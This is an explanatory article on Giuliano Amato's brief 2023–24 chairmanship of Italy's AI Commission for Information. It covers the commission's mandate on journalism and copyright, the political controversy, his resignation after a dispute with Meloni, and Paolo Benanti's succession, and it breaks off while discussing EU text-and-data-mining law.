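# Giuliano Amato's 2023 appointment to chair Italy's commission on AI and information

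## What was the commission, and what was it asked to do?

In October 2023 the Department for Information and Publishing (Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria), part of the Italian prime minister's administration, set up a ten-member commission to study how artificial intelligence would affect journalism, publishing and copyright. Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary in charge of the department, appointed Giuliano Amato, an 85-year-old former prime minister and former president of the Constitutional Court, as chair. Critics mocked the choice, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni said publicly that it had not been hers. Amato resigned on 5 January 2024. According to ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024), Barachini named Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology, as the new chair the same day.

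The body's full name was the AI Commission for Information (Commissione intelligenza artificiale per l'informazione). The Italian press called it the "algorithms commission", and officials did not always use the proper name either. The Parlamento italiano's *Audizione del Presidente del Comitato per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), the transcript of a hearing with Benanti, calls it a "committee" in its title, and the Council of Europe's *Study on the implication of AI* (2024) calls it the "AI Technical Committee". Fox News reported that Amato would head Italy's artificial intelligence initiatives in general, but the job was much narrower.

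### Italy in 2023

Generative AI (systems trained on large collections of existing material to produce text, images, audio or video) had been a political issue in Italy since the spring of 2023. At the end of March, the independent data protection authority blocked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT over its handling of personal data. OpenAI made changes, and the service returned about four weeks later. On 1 June, the Senate's culture committee took evidence for its own inquiry, *Indagine conoscitiva sull'impatto dell'intelligenza artificiale nei settori di competenza della 7ª Commissione* (Senato della Repubblica, 2023), which singled out ChatGPT.

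Trade unions also pressed Barachini, asking in early July for a meeting about jobs in digital publishing. On 20 July they announced in UILCOM's *Intelligenza artificiale ed editoria* (2023) that he had agreed to open talks in September. The unions expected AI to change people's tasks and working procedures significantly, and they wanted a say in how publishers managed the change.

The Italian commission spent its first weeks without a settled text of the European Union's AI Act, the regulation that would set common rules for the technology. Negotiators reached a political agreement on it only in December 2023. Carlo Bartoli, who led the national council of the Order of Journalists (the profession's official body), told VareseNews (2023) in November that the European rules were very important but that the debate had to go wider. He listed several problems that AI raised for the profession: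 the loss of practical know-how, the oversight of professional ethics, and verification, on which journalistic writing rests.

### A study body under an undersecretary

The prime minister's administration, formally the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, contains departments that work like small ministries. Their powers belong to the prime minister, who can delegate a field to an undersecretary, a junior member of the government without a minister's seat in cabinet. Barachini held delegated powers over information and publishing, according to the preamble to a later decree of the Presidency. He belonged to Forza Italia, which Silvio Berlusconi founded and which was part of Meloni's coalition.

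Law 400 of 1988, which governs the prime minister's office, allows the prime minister to form committees for advice, research or study on specific questions without a parliamentary vote. An undersecretary with delegated powers can do the same within the delegated field. The commission was probably formed under these powers. The Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria's *Relazione sull'attività svolta*, the members' report on the commission's work, cites no founding decree and states only that the commission was established at the department.

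The delegation also explains an error in some foreign coverage. Boing Boing's *Italy appoints 85 year old with no AI knowledge to head AI commission* (2023) credited the appointment to Meloni, but Barachini made it. According to Fox News, nobody had told Meloni beforehand.

A commission of this kind can invite people to speak and can write up its conclusions. It cannot make rules, impose fines or put a bill before parliament. Nor can it compel anyone to attend, a power the Italian constitution gives to parliamentary committees of inquiry. In L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Algoritmi*, Walter Ferri wrote that the commission functioned essentially as a think tank and that the government could ignore the experts it had picked. He suggested that ministers might find the advice too restrictive for economic growth, or that the advice might be lost in the rivalry between Forza Italia and Meloni's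 party, Fratelli d'Italia, ahead of the 2024 European elections.

An opinion piece in nss magazine, *We need young people, not old people, to regulate AI*, likened the chair to a master of ceremonies whose only real power was to set the agenda, and predicted that the commission would at most write up its hearings. It considered the lower house's committee on productive activities, chaired by Alberto Gusmeroli, more likely to influence future law. That committee's work was meant to contribute to a fast-track bill planned by the enterprise minister, Adolfo Urso.

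This is a fair account of the commission's formal powers, but it leaves out the informal route to legislation. Barachini, who unlike the commission was part of a government that drafts bills, said that the commission's observations on copyright could become the basis of a legislative proposal.

### The mandate

Studio Legale Finocchiaro, the law firm run by commission member Giusella Finocchiaro, reported in a short notice, *AI and media*, that the department wanted a study of AI's impact on publishing and information. It said the commission would start work on 24 October with hearings of the main interested parties, and that its first goal was a report for the government. Wired Italy, in a passage that Boing Boing quoted, described the job as weighing risks and opportunities in the publishing market and in journalism.

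In a statement that L'Indipendente reproduced, undersecretary Barachini named two commitments: to defend copyright, and to defend original journalistic work and editorial responsibility, meaning that someone answers for what a publication prints. The commission's task does not seem to have changed under the new chair, since Benanti described it in *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell'AI* as mainly studying the effects of AI on the industry.

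The mandate included opportunities, and the members discussed them in the report of the Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria. They noted that some news organisations already used AI to generate sports reports, weather forecasts and market summaries. They thought it could also adapt articles to different platforms, tailor them to individual readers and take over repetitive work, freeing journalists for investigation. Most of the report, however, deals with risks.

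### The problems behind it

The developers of a language model collect a very large body of text, convert it into a form that software can process, and extract patterns from it. Newspaper articles are useful for this because professionals write and check them, and developers who appeared before the commission agreed that content of this quality matters for training. Publishers own the copyright in the articles, and many had never agreed to this use. The report of the Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria cites a 2023 white paper by the News Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, which found that developers used news content extensively and generally without permission. The association has an interest in the matter, but publishers' behaviour at the time suggests that the concern was widespread. The Associated Press had sold OpenAI a licence to part of its archive, while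 the Guardian, the New York Times, CNN and the BBC had blocked ChatGPT's automated collectors from their sites. Google told the commission that since September 2023 it had let publishers decide whether its chatbot, Bard, could draw on their pages.

A separate problem arises when the finished system answers questions. A conventional search engine returns links, and a reader who clicks on one sees the advertising that pays for the newspaper's article. A chatbot can give the answer on its own page, so the reader may never visit the newspaper's site. FIEG, the Italian federation of newspaper publishers, told the commission that this threatened advertising revenue and that chatbots tended to repeat portions of articles in their replies. News aggregators, which repackage other outlets' stories and offer them free, had already weakened publishers' position. Some witnesses also expected unfair competition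 from new sites that would fill their pages mostly with machine-written text and sell advertising against it. Much of this was still a forecast in late 2023, as FIEG was describing what would happen if answers replaced links.

FNSI, the national journalists' union, was most worried about the jobs of those who mainly compile material, who make up a significant share of the workforce. The commission's members had no figures for Italian newsrooms. They cited an International Monetary Fund study of January 2024, which estimated that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI and that roughly half of those might suffer from it. The estimate covers whole economies, so it gives little idea of what would happen to a newspaper. Benanti, the new chair, told a parliamentary committee on 18 January 2024 that newsrooms without journalists could come to exist, Agenzia Vista reported. He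 asked how a democracy could go on having journalists if publishers could not afford to keep them.

The last main worry was fabricated news. Generative systems can write false stories that are hard to tell from true ones, and can make deepfakes, which are convincing but false images, recordings or videos of real people or events. These systems can also mislead the journalists who use them, because their workings are obscure and a reporter may be unable to check where a statement came from. The report of the Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria includes a survey of Italian adults that the polling firm BVA Doxa carried out from 17 to 20 January 2024. About 87% of respondents thought AI could help create false news that was ever harder to detect, and 65% thought it could help check the quality of information, so many evidently believed both.

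### The members

Amato brought expertise in constitutional law to the commission. Benanti taught ethics, bioethics and the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. The university's *Appointment / Chairman IA Commision for Information* (2024) records that on 26 October, two days after the commission was due to start work, he was also called to join the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Finocchiaro is a law professor who specialises in the internet and digital technology.

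Fox News described some of the ten members only by their posts: a research director at a centre for artificial intelligence, the director of the National Research Council's institute for networks and high-performance computing, and a number of university professors and other experts. Giuseppe F. Italiano, deputy rector for AI at Luiss University in Rome, was a member at some point, according to *Stuck in the Future*, a pamphlet with articles by Michelangelo Gennaro, Giulia Tommasi and others. It is not clear whether he was one of the original ten or joined later. The commission's own report has no list of members.

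According to nss magazine, all ten members of the commission were academics and experts, and none was an entrepreneur with first-hand knowledge of the market. The magazine also complained that none was under forty. The commission heard witnesses from the industry, first from the publishers' federation, the journalists' union and the Order of Journalists, and then from Google, Meta and Microsoft.

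### The Butti committee

Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation and a member of Fratelli d'Italia, also had a group of AI experts in the prime minister's administration, which took shape within weeks of Barachini's. In July 2023 an interministerial committee decided to revise Italy's AI programme for 2022–2024. A decree of 13 October then created a coordination committee to support Butti directly, and the Court of Auditors registered the decree on 3 November, according to a later decree of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026).

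Butti presented the committee to the press on 9 November. AgID, the government's digital agency, announced in *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023) that the committee's thirteen members would help write the national AI strategy, due in early 2024. Gianluigi Greco, a professor of computer science at the University of Calabria and president of the Italian association for AI, coordinated the committee. The other members included an astrophysicist, several engineers, a constitutional lawyer, a professor of marketing and the president of the National Research Council. AgID provided a technical secretariat to organise meetings and help with drafting.

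AgID attributed the founding decree to Butti, while the 2026 decree attributes it to the prime minister. Both can be correct, because an undersecretary with delegated powers can sign in the prime minister's place.

On paper the two bodies had different jobs. The Butti committee sat in the Department for Digital Transformation and dealt with AI across the economy; AgID's announcement mentions health care, industrial automation, education and transport. Barachini's commission dealt with one sector, information. But Ferri wrote in L'Indipendente that the two shared subjects and objectives, and feared that they would get in each other's way. Benanti belonged to both and chaired one of them from January 2024. Ferri argued that Benanti would either bring the two groups into line, which would remove the need for two, or end up as a servant of two masters, like a character in a Goldoni comedy.

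Ferri overstated the overlap in objectives, because a national strategy and a report on the press are different products. The worry about overlapping subject matter had more merit, and copyright was the obvious source of conflict. A rule about training on newspaper articles protects publishers but burdens anyone who wants to build AI models in Italy, so each undersecretary had a reason to want control of it. The two departments later had to negotiate over the government's AI bill, and Creatori di Futuro's *La fabbrica AI di San Pietro* identifies copyright as the particular subject of their discussions.

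## Why was Amato chosen, and how was the choice received?

Barachini chose Amato, a constitutional lawyer who had twice been prime minister and had no training in computing, to chair the commission. The leaders of two parties in the governing coalition disliked the choice, an opposition MP attacked it, and newspapers joked about it. Their objections differed, and some were much better than others.

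### Amato's career

Amato, born in Turin in 1938, studied law at Pisa and Columbia University, and taught constitutional law at La Sapienza University in Rome from 1975 to 1997. He entered parliament as a Socialist in 1983. For most of the next four years he was an undersecretary to Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, in the same office that would later house the commission. He later ran the treasury twice and the interior ministry once.

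Amato first became prime minister in June 1992 and lasted ten months. Corruption scandals were ending the careers of a generation of Italian politicians, and currency speculation drove the lira out of the European Monetary System. Amato responded by drastically cutting the budget deficit. At the end of his term he promised parliament that he would retire from politics, but he returned as prime minister from April 2000 to June 2001, leading a centre-left coalition. The European Public Law Organization's *Members' Short Bios* (2023) attributes his nickname, "dottor Sottile" ("subtle doctor"), to his political acumen. The nickname originally belonged to the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus.

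From November 1994 to December 1997, between his two premierships, Amato headed the Italian competition authority. That experience is somewhat relevant to the commission's work, because publishers' complaints about search engines and chatbots are partly about market power. However, it was dated, since he left the authority the year before Google became a company.

President Giorgio Napolitano appointed Amato in 2013 to the Constitutional Court, which decides whether Italian laws comply with the constitution. His fellow judges elected him its president in January 2022, when he was 83. FIRSTonline's *Corte costituzionale, Giuliano Amato è il nuovo presidente* reported that the vote was unanimous, but the court was following its practice of choosing the most senior judge, so the vote is weak evidence that his colleagues held him in special esteem. The same article mentions recent speculation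 that he might become President of the Republic, who serves a seven-year term. He left the court in September 2022.

None of these jobs had much to do with technology, but Amato had taken an interest in AI before Barachini picked him. On 22 May 2023, La Stampa (2023) published an article on the subject that appears to be by him, since his photograph and age accompany it. It was linked to a study of AI from the publishing arm of the National Research Council. In a highlighted line, the article predicted that computers could replace doctors and lawyers in collecting precedents. It ended with Dante's image of the sea closing over a ship that has sailed too far, and concluded that humanity was still some way from those waters and that everyone was responsible for keeping it from reaching them.

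### How Barachini made the appointment

Barachini came from the industry the commission was to study. According to Luiss University's biography *Alberto Barachini*, he was born in Pisa in 1972 and began as a journalist in 1994 at the newspaper Il Tirreno. In 1999 he moved to Mediaset, the Berlusconi family's television group, where he worked in news and reported from several countries, including Iraq. He became a senator in 2018 and for the next four years chaired the parliamentary committee that oversees RAI, the state broadcaster.

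Barachini's reasons for choosing Amato are poorly documented. The two commitments he named for the commission, protecting copyright and editorial responsibility, are largely legal, and a former president of the Constitutional Court would have given its recommendations more weight. nss magazine suggested that the appointment was also meant partly to reassure professions worried about what AI would do to their work. This is plausible, given how hard the unions had pressed Barachini over the summer, but it is the magazine's guess, and he may never have said it. Amato's Socialist past may also have mattered less to Forza Italia than to Meloni's party, because Forza Italia took in many former Socialists in the 1990s.

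The news was out by Monday 23 October 2023, the day before the commission was due to start work, when a user of X joked about Amato's first day on the job. Wired Italy's report reached English-speaking readers through the technology site ReadWrite, which credited the appointment to Barachini but wrongly gave his first name as Alfredo. Boing Boing quoted that passage but also claimed, on the same page, that Meloni had made the choice.

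The Italian evidence supports ReadWrite's account. Meloni later denied that the choice was her initiative. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister and leader of the League, told the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that he shared her misgivings, which he would be unlikely to say if she had nominated Amato. ANSA reported that Barachini announced Amato's successor, so Barachini seems to have had the power to fill the post.

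It is less clear who apologised to Meloni. Fox News attributed the phrase "communication mix-up" to "the undersecretary of the presidency of the Technological Innovation Council" and reported that he had apologised for making the appointment without informing her. Italy has no such council. The title looks like a garbled translation of Butti's, which is undersecretary for innovation at the Presidency of the Council of Ministers. But Butti had not appointed Amato, so he had nothing to apologise for. The most likely explanation is that Butti described the affair as a mix-up, Barachini apologised, and the two men were confused somewhere between the Italian reports and the Fox News one.

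Butti was setting up his own AI strategy committee at the time. According to Decode39, an English-language site on Italian affairs, he told ANSA that Meloni was "very attentive to the issue" and would shortly prepare further measures. So Meloni had plans for AI, and a trusted undersecretary working on them, when she learned that a junior member of another party had appointed a former prime minister to chair a separate AI commission.

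### The reaction inside the government

The Telegraph reported that Meloni was "irritated", and Fox News repeated its account. Her possible reasons include not being consulted, the appointment coming from Forza Italia, and the choice of Amato himself.

The complaint about procedure is the best documented, because the reported apology was specifically for that. Barachini may not have needed Meloni's permission, but giving the job to one of her predecessors without calling her first was still a political mistake.

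The timing made the quarrel worse. Fox News wrongly called Forza Italia an opposition party, but it was part of the government. The Telegraph linked the strain between the two parties to a scandal involving Meloni's partner, who presented a programme on a Mediaset channel (Fox News called him her husband, but they had not married). On 20 October, after another Mediaset programme had broadcast embarrassing off-air recordings of him, Meloni announced that they had separated. Some people alleged that Forza Italia was involved. Nothing suggests that the recordings and the appointment were connected, but the appointment meant that a Forza Italia politician who had been a Mediaset journalist surprised her that same week.

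The coalition parties were also in a longer contest over who controlled which policy. *La guerra nel centrodestra per il controllo dei media*, a later commentary in the Catholic online daily La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, describes a tacit bargain in which Fratelli d'Italia would lead on AI and Forza Italia would have the decisive say on television, partly because of Mediaset's interests. If such a bargain already existed in October 2023, a prominent AI commission under a Forza Italia undersecretary would have conflicted with it. The commentary presents the bargain as an interpretation of the coalition's behaviour, and nobody has documented it.

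Amato had spoken about Meloni in New York in April 2023, in a conversation with the journalist Mario Platero that La Voce di New York reported. He said the Italian centre-right was less extreme than many had expected, and certainly far from the traditionalist right seen in Florida. He thought Meloni's problem was her roots. She had started out in the youth wing of the Italian Social Movement, a party that former fascists founded after the Second World War, and Amato wondered whether she would have "the strength and the will" to distance herself from fascism. He thought this should not be impossible, because Gianfranco Fini, an earlier leader from the same tradition, had begun the process by calling fascism the absolute evil, and Meloni had only to complete it.

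Amato's criticism came with a compliment, and that day he also criticized the opposition Democratic Party, which he said had lost its structure. Still, he had publicly questioned the prime minister's willingness to break with fascism, and six months later a member of her government gave him a post. She probably remembered his New York remarks, but the reports from October do not mention them as a cause of her irritation.

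Salvini objected to Amato's profession, saying, "Putting a constitutionalist in charge of artificial intelligence I find curious" (nss magazine's translation). Because Meloni and Salvini both opposed the choice, Barachini could count on support from at most one of the coalition's three largest parties, his own.

### The opposition and the press

Emma Pavanelli, an MP for the opposition Five Star Movement, used the appointment to criticise the whole government, though the prime minister disliked it as much as she did. Pavanelli said Italy was becoming a "dinosaur-ocracy", unable to take its young people into account.

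La Stampa, which had published the article on AI in May, asked whether Amato knew "what an algorithm is" and whether he could look it up on Google. The newspaper argued that Italy had plenty of capable young people but passed them over because it suffered from "Albus Dumbledore syndrome", named after the aged headmaster in the Harry Potter novels. Il Tempo, a conservative daily in Rome, said the choice had left many people dumbfounded and pointed out that other countries, including the United Kingdom, had picked younger and more experienced specialists.

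nss magazine took much the same line at greater length. It doubted that a man of 85 could have a real point of view on technology, invited readers to imagine explaining algorithms to their grandfathers, and thought he might as well retire. Davide Carboni, the founder of a company called Uniscrow and an adjunct professor at Luiss, made a different criticism, which the magazine quoted: the government saw only the risks of AI and wanted to slow innovation down to protect the status quo. The magazine's complaint that no member of the commission was under forty or came from business belongs with Carboni's, as both concern whose interests the commission would represent.

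Coverage abroad focused mostly on the contrast between Amato's age and the new technology. Boing Boing said it would be unfair to object to his age and instead criticized his lack of experience in AI or information technology. ReadWrite compared him with Ian Hogarth, a 41-year-old technology entrepreneur whom Britain had chosen to lead what ReadWrite called a similar commission. It also doubted that Amato would be open to change, because he had "just made headlines" by blocking referendums on cannabis and end-of-life choices. Those rulings were twenty months old. Amato had presented them to the press as president of the Constitutional Court, but the court decides as a body.

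### Was Amato a bad choice?

The loudest criticism concerned his age, though it was the weakest as a claim about Amato himself. He had led the Constitutional Court until September 2022, and the EPLO profiles listed him in the summer of 2023 as president of another commission. Few people seem to have thought him too old in January 2022, when some were discussing him as a possible head of state. Radio Radicale's *Presentazione del libro* (2026) records that in July 2026, aged 88, he took part in a debate in Rome on Luisa Torchia's book about digital power. Barachini could not have known that in 2023, but it suggests that Amato was able to follow the subject.

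Pavanelli objected to the exclusion of young people, and Amato's vigour, however great, could not answer that. People starting out in journalism in 2023 had decades of work ahead of them in whatever industry remained after AI, and the commission, with nobody under forty, had no member in that position. Fixing this would have required appointing younger members, which replacing Amato with a 60-year-old would not have done.

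His lack of technical training was more serious. The commission was going to question Google, Meta and Microsoft about how their systems used newspaper articles, and a chair who could not follow the answers would have had to rely on others to notice when they were evasive. The article in La Stampa suggests that Amato had thought about AI in general terms, but it doesn't show that he could judge a claim about training data.

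Other members could provide technical expertise, since the ten included specialists in computing and in the ethics of technology. The chair's job was to organise their work and turn it into advice that a government might use, and Amato had far more practice at this than any engineer on the list was likely to have. The comparison with Hogarth also fails because his taskforce examined the safety of the most advanced AI models, which is entirely technical work, while Amato's commission was to study the effect of AI on the press.

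Many of the questions before the commission were legal, such as whether copying an article to train a model infringes copyright or is covered by an exception, how a publisher can refuse, and who is responsible when a machine writes something false and a newspaper prints it. This is the best answer to Salvini, but it is a stronger argument for choosing a lawyer than for choosing Amato in particular. Copyright in Italy rests heavily on European Union law and is a specialism of its own. Finocchiaro, the internet lawyer among the members, was closer to the subject than Amato. As a constitutional lawyer, Amato could add a view of press freedom, which the Italian constitution protects, and of how far the state may go in regulating the media.

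Hardly anyone seems to have made this case in public at the time. nss magazine, one of Amato's critics, came closest to defending him when it pointed out that the chair had little real power. That meant he could do less harm, but it didn't suggest he might do any good. If Amato answered the jokes in October or November, his reply attracted little attention.

Amato's politics did not affect his understanding of copyright or chatbots, and governments often appoint respected figures from the other side to such bodies, partly because it makes the advice look independent. But an advisory commission depends on the goodwill of those it advises. ANSA reported in January that Barachini intended to present the commission's first report to Meloni and Butti. Butti had his own experts, and Meloni had been annoyed by Amato's appointment since before the first hearing.

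## What did Amato do and say as chair, and why did he leave?

Amato chaired the commission for a little over ten weeks, counting from the planned start of work on 24 October 2023 to his resignation on 5 January 2024. The commission spent much of that time hearing witnesses and had not yet produced a report when he left. He resigned over a dispute about the Constitutional Court that was unrelated to AI.

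### The hearings

Finocchiaro's law firm had announced that hearings would start on 24 October, but the commission's members say they took place in November, December and January. If the members met in October, they were probably organising their work. According to the report of the Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria, the witnesses appeared in this order: the publishers' federation FIEG, the journalists' union FNSI, the Order of Journalists, Google, Meta, a journalist whom the members call only Dr Fontanarosa, and Microsoft. The report gives a date only for FIEG's hearing, which was on 7 November.

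At least four of the seven witnesses seem to have appeared under Amato. Google told the commission about a tool it had offered publishers since September "of this year", which must mean 2023, so it testified before the end of December. FIEG, FNSI and the Order had testified before Google. Microsoft, the last witness, probably appeared after Amato left. Barachini said on 5 January that the commission would resume work after the Christmas holidays, so any January hearing most likely took place under the new chair. Meta and Fontanarosa could have appeared under either man. The report does not record who asked which questions, so Amato's own part in the hearings is unknown.

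FIEG complained to the commission about copying and lost advertising, but it also said that AI offered publishers significant opportunities and that the industry had already started writing its own codes of conduct.

Barachini's department had changed the rules on public money for news agencies. To get a state contract, an agency now had to give journalists permanent jobs and pay them at least the minimum in the national agreement, and the contract was worth more if the agency employed more journalists. The union FNSI, which feared for journalists who mainly compile material, welcomed this last rule. It gives agencies a reason not to replace journalists with software, though only if the extra money outweighs the savings.

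The members attributed few statements to a particular technology company. The developers described ways of protecting publishers' rights, including Google's tool. Some witnesses, presumably developers too, warned that AI models would get noticeably worse if publishers withdrew their work en masse. The warning suits the companies, but it also strengthens the publishers' case for payment, because it implies that the models need their work.

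Publishers and journalists wanted a label on anything made with AI. The developers said they were working on common technical standards for identifying artificial content, especially photos and video, and Google was also developing its own marking systems. This focus on images would do little to help identify AI-written articles, though text is most of what a newspaper publishes. Some witnesses added that algorithms could help detect false content as well as produce it.

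The members noted that the witnesses had discussed new jobs for journalists, such as fact-checking and debunking false stories, and the training these jobs would require. They did not attribute any position by name to the Order, Meta, Fontanarosa or Microsoft.

The report can't be taken as a statement of Amato's views. According to its footnotes, the drafters consulted their online sources between 11 and 26 January 2024, after he had left. Benanti signed the report on 25 March.

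### Amato's views on AI

Amato's fullest known statement on AI predates the commission. *La scienza non giochi a fare Dio* (Amato, 2023), published in La Stampa in May 2023, was an extract from his preface to *Intelligenza artificiale: distingue frequenter*. This short book was by the scientific council of the Cortile dei Gentili, a foundation close to the Vatican that promotes dialogue between believers and non-believers. The Latin in its title comes from a Jesuit maxim, "never deny, seldom affirm, often distinguish." Benanti wrote the chapter on the history of AI, so he and Amato had appeared in the same book five months before the commission was due to meet.

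In the preface, Amato distinguished limits that the law should set from limits that only researchers can set for themselves. In Amato's view, the law should decide where machines may replace people, and he saw no harm in machines collecting precedents or carrying out complex operations at high speed. He thought the law should also decide where a human must always have the last word, for example in using weapons in war or convicting a defendant.

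He left other matters to conscience. He thought researchers had already begun "playing God" by trying to extend human abilities without limit, far beyond neutralising hereditary diseases, and by trying to give AI emotions, feelings and thoughts about the future. He strongly hinted that everyone, not only Christians, had reason to object. But if the law and the researchers' moral code both held firm, he thought, people could trust AI calmly. They need not be alarmed if they couldn't tell Schubert's Unfinished Symphony from a version partly completed by computer. Teachers could learn to tell, by talking to a student, whether ChatGPT had written the student's paper.

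Amato gave no reason why the law could not also restrain researchers who try to build machines with feelings. Conscience is a doubtful safeguard when many of them work for competing companies.

The preface does not discuss newspapers, copyright or false news. Cinzia Caporale's introduction to the book warns that AI could spread disinformation and manipulate public opinion, but she had ChatGPT write that passage and then translated it. If Amato had applied his test to journalism, the result might have worried FNSI, because collecting precedents is compiling work, much like the jobs the union wanted to protect.

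Little is recorded of what Amato said about AI while he was chair, and his best-documented words from those weeks are about leaving. Two months after he left, on 11 March 2024, he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on the quality of legislation. The transcript, *Audizione del Prof. Giuliano Amato* (Camera dei deputati, 2024), shows that he spoke mainly about the government's overuse of emergency decrees and did not mention AI. He came closest to the commission's subject when he discussed how politicians communicate. He suggested public funding for parties that organise discussions with citizens, and joked that a one-line decree should ban politicians from hiring communications advisers, which would force them to talk to people directly.

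### The quarrel over the Constitutional Court

On 1 January 2024 La Repubblica published an interview with Amato about the year ahead. He spoke of "a populist right" and "democracy at risk", Agasso (2024) reported in La Stampa. According to L'Indipendente's summary, he warned that a political slide towards the positions of Hungary and Poland was endangering Italian democracy.

Governments in both countries had clashed with their constitutional courts. Hungary's ruling party changed how parliament chose judges and enlarged the court. Poland's Law and Justice government installed its own judges and for a time refused to publish rulings it disliked. The comparison was sensitive in Italy, where parliament elects five of the Constitutional Court's fifteen judges. One of those seats had been empty since November 2023 and three more would fall vacant in December 2024, so Meloni's majority could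 expect a large say in filling them.

Meloni answered on 4 January, at an end-of-year press conference that she had twice postponed for health reasons. Her opening remarks, which the government published in English as *President Meloni's press conference* (Governo italiano, 2024), discussed AI at some length. She said she was very worried about its effect on employment, because earlier machines had mainly replaced physical work and AI could replace the intellect. She promised to make it a priority of Italy's G7 presidency, told the journalists that theirs was one of the professions at risk, and said she hoped they could work on the problem together. She did not mention in these remarks that the government already had a commission working on that problem.

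When Amato came up, Meloni said she was shocked by his statements about the Court. She also disowned his appointment. L'Indipendente quoted her as saying, "I believe it is known that it is not my initiative". Simonetta Fiori, who interviewed Amato for La Repubblica that October, summarised Meloni's complaint: Amato wanted only left-wing judges, when it was now the right's turn to choose.

Amato replied through Corriere della Sera that she had misunderstood him. In the passage Agasso reported, he said he had "absolutely" not discussed the election of judges. He was concerned about whether politicians would accept the Court's decisions, whoever had elected its members. He added that until then other members of her majority had raised that question, but she had not.

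Amato denied having said that a right-wing majority should not choose judges. If he had meant that, Meloni would have had a good answer, because the constitution gives parliament five seats on the Court and does not restrict which parties may fill them, and earlier majorities had put forward people close to them. But his examples made him easy to misunderstand. The Hungarian and Polish governments had interfered with appointments, so anyone who heard him mention those countries could reasonably have thought of that first.

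His later statements support his account of what he meant. In *Il diritto e la politica*, an interview with a Florentine law review, Amato (2024) explained that the Court necessarily works against majorities, because parliamentary majorities make the laws it strikes down. It may do so only when a law conflicts with the Constitution, not when it offends the judges' own opinions. He also conceded that on bioethical questions, where majorities now struggle to decide anything, politicians can come to see courts as rivals, and he called this a danger to the separation of powers.

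He returned to the subject in La Repubblica on 13 October 2024, after the government had failed to get Francesco Saverio Marini, Meloni's legal adviser, elected to the Court. Amato told Fiori (2024), in *Non si può lottizzare la Corte costituzionale. Serve condivisione*, that he had no objection to Marini and that parties had always proposed their own candidates. He objected that the government had tried to elect Marini without first seeking the opposition's agreement, since the constitution requires a three-fifths majority precisely to make the parties share the decision. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wanted only left-wing judges, although he said it nine months after the quarrel and had had time to choose his words.

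In the same interview he said he worried about Hungary and Poland because a majority might attack the courts for protecting migrants, homosexuals and prisoners, whom populist right-wing parties dislike. He said Italy was far from this and no Orbán was on the way, but he saw a revival of political cultures that would not tolerate any authority above the majority. Italy's founders, he said, had created the Court because parliamentary majorities had followed every formality in passing the laws behind the horrors of Nazism and fascism.

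### The resignation

Amato announced his resignation on 5 January, the day after the press conference. He told Corriere della Sera that he would certainly leave, because the commission belonged to the prime minister's administration and his appointment had turned out not to be the prime minister's initiative. "It's a pity, they lose something," he added, according to Agasso.

L'Indipendente attributed his departure to frustration at Meloni's criticism, a more personal reason than the one in Agasso's quotation. Both probably played a part. An adviser whom the prime minister has publicly disowned has little hope of influencing her. Amato had stayed on even though her disapproval had been known since October, but this time she disowned him herself at a televised press conference, during an argument about the court he had once led.

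In the October interview, Fiori said that Meloni's words had in effect forced Amato to resign. Amato did not dispute this. He called her remarks an "infortunio" (a mishap) and returned to discussing the Court, without mentioning the commission or its work.

### Benanti takes over

Barachini named Benanti as the new chair the same day. He told ANSA that he had come to know Benanti's "competence and balance" during the commission's months of work. Benanti was already a member and knew the evidence. At 50, he was 35 years younger than Amato, and he advised Pope Francis on AI, so his appointment addressed most of the complaints people had made about Amato in October. He also sat on Butti's committee.

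Benanti had been more specific about information than Amato was in his preface. In a La Stampa interview published two days before the appointment, he said his greatest fear for 2024, a year of elections in much of the West, was that people would use generative AI to manipulate opinion. He also wanted designers to give ChatGPT the capacity to doubt its own answers.

On 18 January Benanti appeared before the parliamentary committee that oversees RAI. Nobody mentions Amato in the transcript published by the Italian parliament. Benanti described the hearings as the first phase of the work and named the main themes emerging from it. These included the future of journalists, the finances of publishers, and the large technology companies, which select and distribute news without a publisher's legal responsibilities. He called these companies the elephant in the room. He argued that American law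 had freed online platforms from liability when they were small so that they could grow, and that this reasoning might no longer suit companies worth more than many states.

Benanti doubted that marking AI-generated content would be enough, because a company can move outside the European Union and forgers can get round a watermark just as they counterfeit banknotes. He preferred to mark what people had written and taken responsibility for, and compared this to the padlock a browser shows beside a secure website. For false content, he suggested legally requiring distributors to remove it quickly when an authority asked, though he admitted this idea needed more study.

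Maria Elena Boschi, an MP for the centrist party Italia Viva, asked whether the commission would propose legislation. Benanti replied that the members were still drafting, even on weekends, and that their text would probably separate what Italy could already do with existing tools from what would require new rules.

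## What did the commission propose, and what came of it?

The commission's report runs to 30 pages, nearly half of them an appendix on copyright, disinformation and the witnesses' concerns. Benanti signed it on 25 March 2024, eleven weeks after he replaced Amato. The members presented their proposals as a first set of urgent measures. The most ambitious was a national law requiring AI developers to keep a register of the news content they train on. Italy passed an AI law eighteen months later, but it doesn't require a register and omits most of the commission's other ideas on copyright.

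### Why publishers can rarely prove a breach

Copyright lets the owner of an article decide who may copy it. Developers cannot train a language model without copying, and they may make several copies of an article while preparing their training material. Each copy needs the owner's permission unless the law makes an exception.

EU copyright law makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 3 of Directive 2019/790, the EU's copyright directive, covers scientific research by universities and similar bodies. Article 4 allows everyone else, including companies working for profit, to mine works they have lawful access to unless the owner has reserved that right. Under Article 4(3), owners must make this reservation, usually called an opt-out, in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice for material on the open web.

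Lawyers dispute whether Article 4 was meant for generative AI, but the AI Act treats it as applicable by requiring developers to respect opt-outs made under it. In the report of the Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria, the members also listed a specific negotiated payment as a condition, which Article 4 does not require. Their argument from the "three-step test" in international copyright treaties was stronger. The test limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. A publisher could argue that a chatbot fails the test if its answers replace visits to the newspaper's site.

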